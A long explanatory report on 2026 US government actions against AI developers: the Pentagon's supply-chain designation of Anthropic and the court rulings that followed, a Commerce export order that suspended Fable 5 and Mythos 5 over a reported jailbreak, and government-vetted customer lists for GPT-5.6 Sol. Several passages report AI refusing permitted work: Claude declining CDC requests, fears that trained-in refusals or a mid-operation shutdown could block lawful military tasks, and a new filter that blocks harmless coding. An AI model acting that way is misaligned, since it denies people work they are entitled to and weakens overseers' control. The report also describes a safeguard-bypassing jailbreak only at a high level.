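Congress wrote the older law, Section 3252, because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. It covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. The second law, Section 4713, dates from 2018 and also covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. Howard and Lerman's *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (2026) discusses the government's recent restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those restrictions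 are closer to what Congress seems to have had in mind than a contract dispute with an American company is.

Hegseth declared that nobody who did business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which went well beyond either law. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this. Under his declaration, a firm that used Claude to help write logistics software for the army, and also for its own payroll, would have had to give up Claude completely or lose its army work. Under the designation that is still in force, the firm couldn't use Claude in its work for the army but could keep it for payroll.

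Many companies reacted before anyone had clarified the difference. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had to rebuild products containing work done with Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue was still growing. Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked the measures.

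### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It contested the one made under the older law before Lin in San Francisco, and the one made under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the orders and the designation before her but didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war.

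Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the older law's definition, because openly insisting on contract terms isn't covert sabotage. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael had written the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

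On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

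The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split, but not why the majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted after looking at the same events.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority had read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic argues that this reading could cover every government contractor. The objection is strong, since every supplier arranges how its own product works. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is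 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the government.

While that request is pending, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Other federal agencies may use Claude. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two exclusions in the court record, and he didn't explain the difference.

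### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In an assessment dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. On 17 March, he told Lin's court that this was reasonably likely. A week later he dropped the claim and described only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that live access was not the department's "true concern".

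Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, had told the court that Anthropic hands each Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and can't access it afterwards. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. The government offered no evidence against this account. The table compares this arrangement with the commercial version of Claude that Anthropic runs itself.

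| What Anthropic can do | Commercial Claude, on computers Anthropic runs | Claude Gov, on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Read requests | Yes, within its privacy rules | No |
| Block a request with an outside filter | Yes | No. A monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them |
| Change or shut down the model | Yes | No |
| Enforce its usage policy | By filtering requests or suspending the customer | Only through the contract |
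| Install a new version | When it chooses | Only after the Pentagon tests and approves it |
| Train the model to refuse some requests | Yes | Yes, before delivery |

So the Pentagon's first fear would have been reasonable about the commercial version of Claude. In 2025, that version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon cited the incident as a reason for distrust, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which has no outside filter that can intervene.

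A contractor or cloud company that runs the Pentagon's computers could presumably still switch off Claude Gov. The Pentagon would need to address that risk in its contract with that company. Excluding Anthropic does not remove the same risk for another developer's model.

The last row of the table is the best argument for the D.C. Circuit's majority. Model-level refusals are part of the weights, so Anthropic can influence what a model will do on a network the company can't enter. Pentagon testers can give a new model realistic tasks and reject it if it fails, but they might miss a refusal that appears only in a rare situation. However, the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. It also told her of no tampering, although it had audited the Anthropic software it already used. That left distrust of the company,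 and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have acted on that distrust consistently. According to Freedom Bunker, it used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

Anthropic kept one kind of leverage after delivering a model, because it could decline to supply the next version. The Pentagon would then have a model that still worked but fell further behind newer ones each month. A customer can plan for that much more easily than for a shutdown in the middle of an operation.

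### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts, so suppliers who signed later presumably accepted it.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was describing a competitor's contract, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works. Who operates the layer matters more. If OpenAI runs it and can change it, OpenAI can block the Pentagon's requests, which Anthropic couldn't do in the same way with Claude Gov. If the Pentagon runs it, OpenAI depends mainly on its contract and the model's training, as Anthropic did.

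OpenAI does set limits of its own elsewhere, such as the ban on offensive operations in its terms for government security work.

### A veto and a condition of sale

The government holds that elected leaders, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president over a war but not Anthropic's chief executive. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force. If every supplier of software, satellites and chips added its own limits, commanders would have to obey rules that no elected body had passed. Somebody must also interpret those rules, and an officer may need to know immediately whether a drone counts as autonomous if a person approves the area but the drone picks the target.

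As an example of what he feared, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, a military customer's objection is understandable. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

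Anthropic holds that a company may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. Anthropic has tested Claude and knows many of the ways the model fails. If it sold Claude for a use in which it expected the model to kill the wrong people, it would share responsibility for those deaths, even if the sale was legal. If a government can punish a supplier for warning about such failures, other suppliers will also give it fewer warnings. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms.

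Both principles are compatible with the Pentagon not buying Claude. The government can walk away if it dislikes a condition proposed before the sale, but it has no such freedom if the supplier can switch the model off during a battle. On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic had set conditions but had no way to switch Claude off. The Pentagon could have ended its contracts with Anthropic and told its contractors to use something else for military work. It's hard to see how the president's ban on Claude at civilian agencies, or Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military supplier, made anybody safer.

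This solution depends on the government being able to buy a comparable model from another company on terms it accepts. If one company's model were far better than the rest, or if all the leading companies excluded the same uses, rejecting those terms would leave the military to fight without the best models. The government would then have a stronger case for compelling a company to supply its model, but Congress should decide that openly, in a law that defines the permitted uses and lets the company object in court.

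## The June 2026 export order that took two models offline worldwide

The Pentagon's designation mainly threatened Anthropic's business with the military and its contractors. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for all users.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter told it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all users. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

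On 26 June, Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, first on its own platforms and then through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most customers had had access to Fable for three days before losing it for almost three weeks.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company withdrew the models worldwide because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic controlled access through an email address, a network address and a registration form. None of these shows whether a user in the United States is American, and the order covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

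Accounts differ on whether the order covered permanent residents (green card holders). Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which the export regulations define. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition excludes citizens and lawful residents. More precisely, it excludes lawful *permanent* residents, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* when discussing which Anthropic employees a control could reach. Someone living in the country lawfully on a temporary work visa still counts as a foreign person. Jeremy Kahn (2026) was therefore too broad when he wrote in Fortune on 15 June that export controls apply to "any noncitizen", even one living in the United States.

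| Who wanted to use Fable | Did the order cover them? |
|---|---|
| An American citizen in Ohio | No |
| A Mexican citizen in Ohio with a green card | No |
| An Indian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa | Yes |
| A Canadian programmer in Toronto | Yes |
| An American citizen working in Paris | Probably, because the licence requirement also applied to exports "to any destination worldwide" |

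The people in the first two rows lost access anyway, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the others. They were also unlikely to get compensation from Anthropic, because its standard terms allow it to suspend a service when the law forbids providing it.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter didn't explain what was wrong with the models. David Sacks, previously the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a last resort. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable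 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the withdrawal, describes a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Neither this statement nor the longer one on 30 June mentions the request that Sacks says Anthropic refused.

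The later statement also includes a case, missing from the first, in which Fable found a flaw and wrote code showing how to exploit it. This is more serious than what Anthropic first described, but every other model Anthropic then tried on the same task could produce the same demonstration. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find all the flaws in Amazon's report.

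Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought Fable had done ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which about 100 security professionals signed, including some at Google and Nvidia. It said that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce the findings. Most of the signatories presumably hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is weaker evidence than Moussouris's opinion about the report's contents, but better evidence of what security professionals could already do with other models.

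Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it. Anthropic had spent two months explaining why Mythos was too dangerous for general release, but that claim was about the model without its filters, and Amazon hadn't shown that anyone could remove them all.

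Whether the finding justified the order depends on what a government should have to show. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if the model gives an adversary something that other available models don't. Anthropic's defence rests on this test. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks the second test deserves more weight than critics give it, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late.

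That is a good reason to act early against a new capability, but it doesn't fit this order well. Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5 and had no way to recall Kimi K2.7. If the danger was what Amazon had found, an adversary could still get it from either model. The government's concern makes more sense if officials saw the report as a sign that somebody would soon get past the rest of Fable's filters and reach the abilities of Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made some progress toward this. But Commerce hasn't published such an argument.

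The government may have had other evidence. Hoefer mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July, he declined to confirm that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had assessed the models' risks itself, and named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that does such work. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. No public evidence shows that Amazon found a serious hole in the safeguards,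 though even strong safeguards can have one.

The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Defense Secretary Hegseth, who was fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain designation, celebrated the order. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials considered Moussouris a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have contributed to the order. One anonymous remark can't establish why Lutnick acted. If Commerce had published its reasons, outsiders could have judged them without guessing at his motives.

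### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for exports that previously had not needed one. The requirement applies at once, without the usual public notice and comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, and no earlier one had cut off every foreigner in the world. Commerce often follows them with a public rule. Their main advantage is speed, because a company that learned of a coming rule could ship its stock before the rule took effect.

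Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give this fear some basis, but found no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could answer that a Russian agent might use an account in Toronto, though that risk would justify checks on suspicious customers abroad more easily than a ban on all customers abroad.

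The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. A powerful new AI model fits that description better than it fits a rule about military intelligence. But the same section sets out a process for identifying such technologies through interagency consultation and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed that process.

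Kessler told the July hearing that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their approval. That answer addresses the first provision, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could skip the process attached to the second.

### Whether an answer to a prompt is an export

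Neither provision helps Commerce unless Anthropic was exporting something. An ordinary export means sending or taking a controlled item out of the country. A **deemed export** means "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. For example, if an American chip maker reveals a controlled production method to a visiting Russian engineer, the regulations treat this as an export to Russia. So when Fable answers foreigners in the United States, this counts as an export only if Anthropic is releasing technology to them.

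The legal case for export control is easiest to make for the model's weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the actual item of technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay says that giving somebody access to them is probably a release. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to repair the safeguards. Mayer Brown also notes that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that Lutnick didn't identify that item.

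Rozenshtein's more ambitious theory is that some of Fable's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations already control some software and equipment for attacking computers, and an answer might be controlled too if it contains the information needed to build such software. When Fable gives a user that answer, Anthropic has plainly released it. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models and not particular answers. Answers that Fable hasn't yet written are only potentially available, and BIS has explained that potential access to technology isn't a release.

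Even if the theory is right, it covers an answer containing a working attack but not a harmless one, such as a translated menu. To justify banning all use by foreigners, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't distinguish between them, so the legal dispute depends on the factual dispute about the jailbreak.

The broadest theory is that merely using the model counts as an export. The main obstacle to this theory is Commerce's own guidance. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS treated remote use of software as a service that export controls don't cover, provided the user gets no technology or source code. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had that power.

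Commerce could respond that a rival can copy a model's abilities from its answers alone, through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused several Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answer shouldn't count as a release just because a rival could use it for distillation.

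This seems right, and distillation is arguably the weaker case for Commerce, because the rival gets a new model that imitates Claude, not Claude's weights. But the comparison helps only foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. A user in Toronto would have to rely on the older opinions about remote services.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could defend itself by claiming an exemption for software that has already spread widely. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but none of them had a copy. Anthropic would have trouble arguing both that its users receive no software and that it has distributed the software to the public.

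Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions Lutnick had cited. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with the letter's text available, calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Judging by the published arguments, Commerce had a fair case for controlling the weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users, who were nearly everyone affected.

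### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated, while a customer, Legion, challenged the order in court. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigation lawyers and employs Canadian programmers in Canada. On 23 June it sued in Washington, asking the court to cancel the order, and signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

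The word "existential" is hard to accept, given that Legion had used Fable for three days and could still use Opus 4.8. Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, had a better point when he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. A court could have answered that, but *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether Commerce had the power it used.

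A temporary order is difficult to test in court. The company that receives it has a reason to settle, because it wants to restore its product quickly and needs the regulator's goodwill. Its customers may be willing to sue, but a settlement removes their most urgent reason to do so.

Congress did not get the details either. The four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The questions included whether the capability was unique to Fable, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix it, what would end the restriction and who would decide. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

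Kessler pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global, he warned that BIS could restrict the distribution of a model whose developer ignored this option, and said that developers now knew this. The R Street Institute notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing, but a developer that saw Anthropic lose its two best models for weeks may reasonably conclude that taking part is effectively mandatory.

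### What Anthropic agreed to

In his 26 June letter restoring access for selected partners, Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also noted, without giving details, a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. When Lutnick withdrew the order four days later, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He didn't explain what had reduced those risks.

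Anthropic's own account is more specific. It trained a new filter, with the government's involvement, that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also made several promises:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
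- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear which of these Commerce required. Anthropic presents them partly as an extension of nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so it might have offered some of them anyway.

Anthropic admitted that the new filter would block more harmless requests during routine coding, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining of this within days. Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed, and any attempt would only weaken the model for defense". She was wrong that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but right about the side effect. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had made Fable worse at some work, even though its own tests suggested that an attacker could do that work with Haiku.

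To avoid another such dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The scale would have given officials and Anthropic specific criteria to argue about on 12 June. But like Hoefer's first test, it gives weight to what other models can do, so a government that prefers the second test may not accept it.

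### The legal position in December 2026

Commerce withdrew the order but did not give up the claim behind it. It has since extended its control over remote use in a related area, the renting of advanced chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips in data centres anywhere in the world if the chips provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based in China and certain other countries, or owned by companies based there. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for such customers.

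This rule doesn't settle whether a prompt is an export. It applies only to chips under American control and only above a high threshold of computing power, so it doesn't cover a programmer in Toronto who asks Fable a question. But it shows Commerce moving away from its old guidance on remote services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to that guidance, and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. In November the Act was still a proposal.

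The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put some model weights on the control list. Commerce had declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule since 2025. Affected companies can read the new chip rule and object to it in public comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies that host models still have no published rule on when foreigners may not use those models, and Commerce could send another letter at any time.

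### Whether identity checks would have prevented the shutdown

Knowing its users' nationality would have partly solved the problem Anthropic describes, by letting it keep Fable running for Americans. With reliable records, a hospital in Ohio could have kept Fable for users who were U.S. citizens or permanent residents, and Anthropic would have had to block only the rest.

Anthropic would have needed much better records than an ordinary identity check produces. A Mexican passport doesn't show whether its owner has a green card, and an American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. Anthropic would also have needed information about people it never deals with, such as the users of another firm's coding assistant built on Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) therefore advised businesses to identify which of their staff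 and contractors were foreign nationals with access to the models, including indirect access through other software. Few businesses could have done that on a Friday evening. No check would stop an American from sending Fable's answers to a colleague abroad.

Better checks would have made the shutdown narrower, but nearly all the benefit would have gone to Americans. Even with perfect records, those the order was aimed at would still have lost Fable, including Legion's programmers in Canada and every company in Europe and Asia. Anthropic would also have had to run the model without its foreign engineers.

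They would also make a similar order easier to issue and to keep in force. The June order ended in under three weeks, perhaps partly because American companies, security experts and members of Congress protested. Many of them had lost a tool they used. If the order had cut off only foreigners, Commerce would probably have faced less pressure and might have kept it in force longer. The European Commission had already warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but it had no vote on US policy.

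A narrow response is still better when the danger is real, because a hospital shouldn't lose a useful model over a threat from somebody else. That is a stronger reason to check identity before giving people a model like Mythos, whose users Anthropic vets anyway, than to record the nationality of everyone who uses Fable. A foreign customer who hands over a passport gets no protection from the next order and makes it easier for Anthropic to carry out.

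## Government-approved customer lists: the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable was still offline, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI released it to about 20 customers on 26 June 2026 and to everyone else 13 days later. This control was milder because nobody lost a model they already relied on, but it gave the government a say in who gets a new model first, which OpenAI and Anthropic had previously decided themselves.

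### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. The order applies to "covered frontier models" but leaves officials to decide which models those are. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for coverage. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has crossed it. Because the test measures only hacking abilities, a model whose sole danger was its knowledge of biology wouldn't be covered.

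Officials also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, described the 30 days as coming before a model's public release. Under the order, they come before the release to partners, which in turn comes before the public release. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a developer could comply and still keep the public waiting for months. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from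 May allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14.

By May, five large American developers were already giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to unreleased models, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The main change for customers was that the government helped choose which partners got access.

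### What "voluntary" meant in June

The order doesn't penalise developers that stay out, and its section on frontier models states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the arrangement "voluntary in form". But another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, so Commerce could still use export law against a developer that declined to take part.

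The framework didn't exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to release it in stages. Two days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Techopedia reported that Lutnick had warned him not to release the model publicly without approval. OpenAI was legally free to ignore a request, but after what had just happened to Anthropic, Altman's choice was hardly voluntary.

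### Two lists on the same day

OpenAI announced the restriction in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The restriction covered Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI described Terra as only about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. The selected customers could use the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not in ChatGPT.

On the same day, Commerce let selected partners use Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the licence its June order required. The two lists looked similar but had different legal force.

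| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Why there was a list | The administration asked for one | Commerce made exceptions to a binding order |
| Who proposed the names | Apparently OpenAI, which told the government who was taking part | Probably Anthropic, since only its chosen partners had used the model before |
| Who approved them | The government, according to most press reports | Commerce |
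| What became public | A statement by OpenAI that named no customers | Parts of Lutnick's letter, through the press |
| How the restriction ended | General release on 9 July | Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, but Anthropic kept the model restricted |

A company missing from Commerce's list couldn't let its foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, even if Anthropic approved. By contrast, if OpenAI had added a twenty-first customer without asking the government, it would have broken no known law and only annoyed officials whose cooperation it needed for the general release.

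### Did the government approve OpenAI's customers?

OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies and that OpenAI hadn't expected officials to have to approve each customer. The Associated Press also described the customers as approved. Techopedia refers to an internal OpenAI memo, first reported by The Information, that described plans for customer-by-customer approval.

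A White House official later seemed to contradict this, denying in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House approves private companies' AI releases. But the denial concerns releases, not the names on a customer list, and may mean only that the White House issues no formal permits.

The government most likely had to agree to each customer, but under an informal understanding and not a legal requirement. OpenAI's wording is consistent with this, because a company has to share names before anyone can approve them, and OpenAI had reasons not to advertise that officials could veto its customers. However, the press reports may share sources, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, and none of them identifies a customer that the government turned down.

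### From a preview to a programme

CAISI carried out more tests during the preview. On 7 July, the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify the Axios report (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). Sol became generally available on 9 July in ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

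OpenAI had called the preview a "short-term step", but about a week after the general release, CNBC reported that the administration was beginning to dictate which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Quartz (2026), summarising that report, describes a new programme, Gold Eagle, that has central authority over which partners get access. The June order had asked for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, but gave it no role in choosing a developer's customers. The reported authority therefore goes well beyond the order.

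The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed on those meetings, who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government's 30-day review, which officials from several offices share, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged developers to submit models close to their final form. Testing an early version may reveal little about the one customers get.

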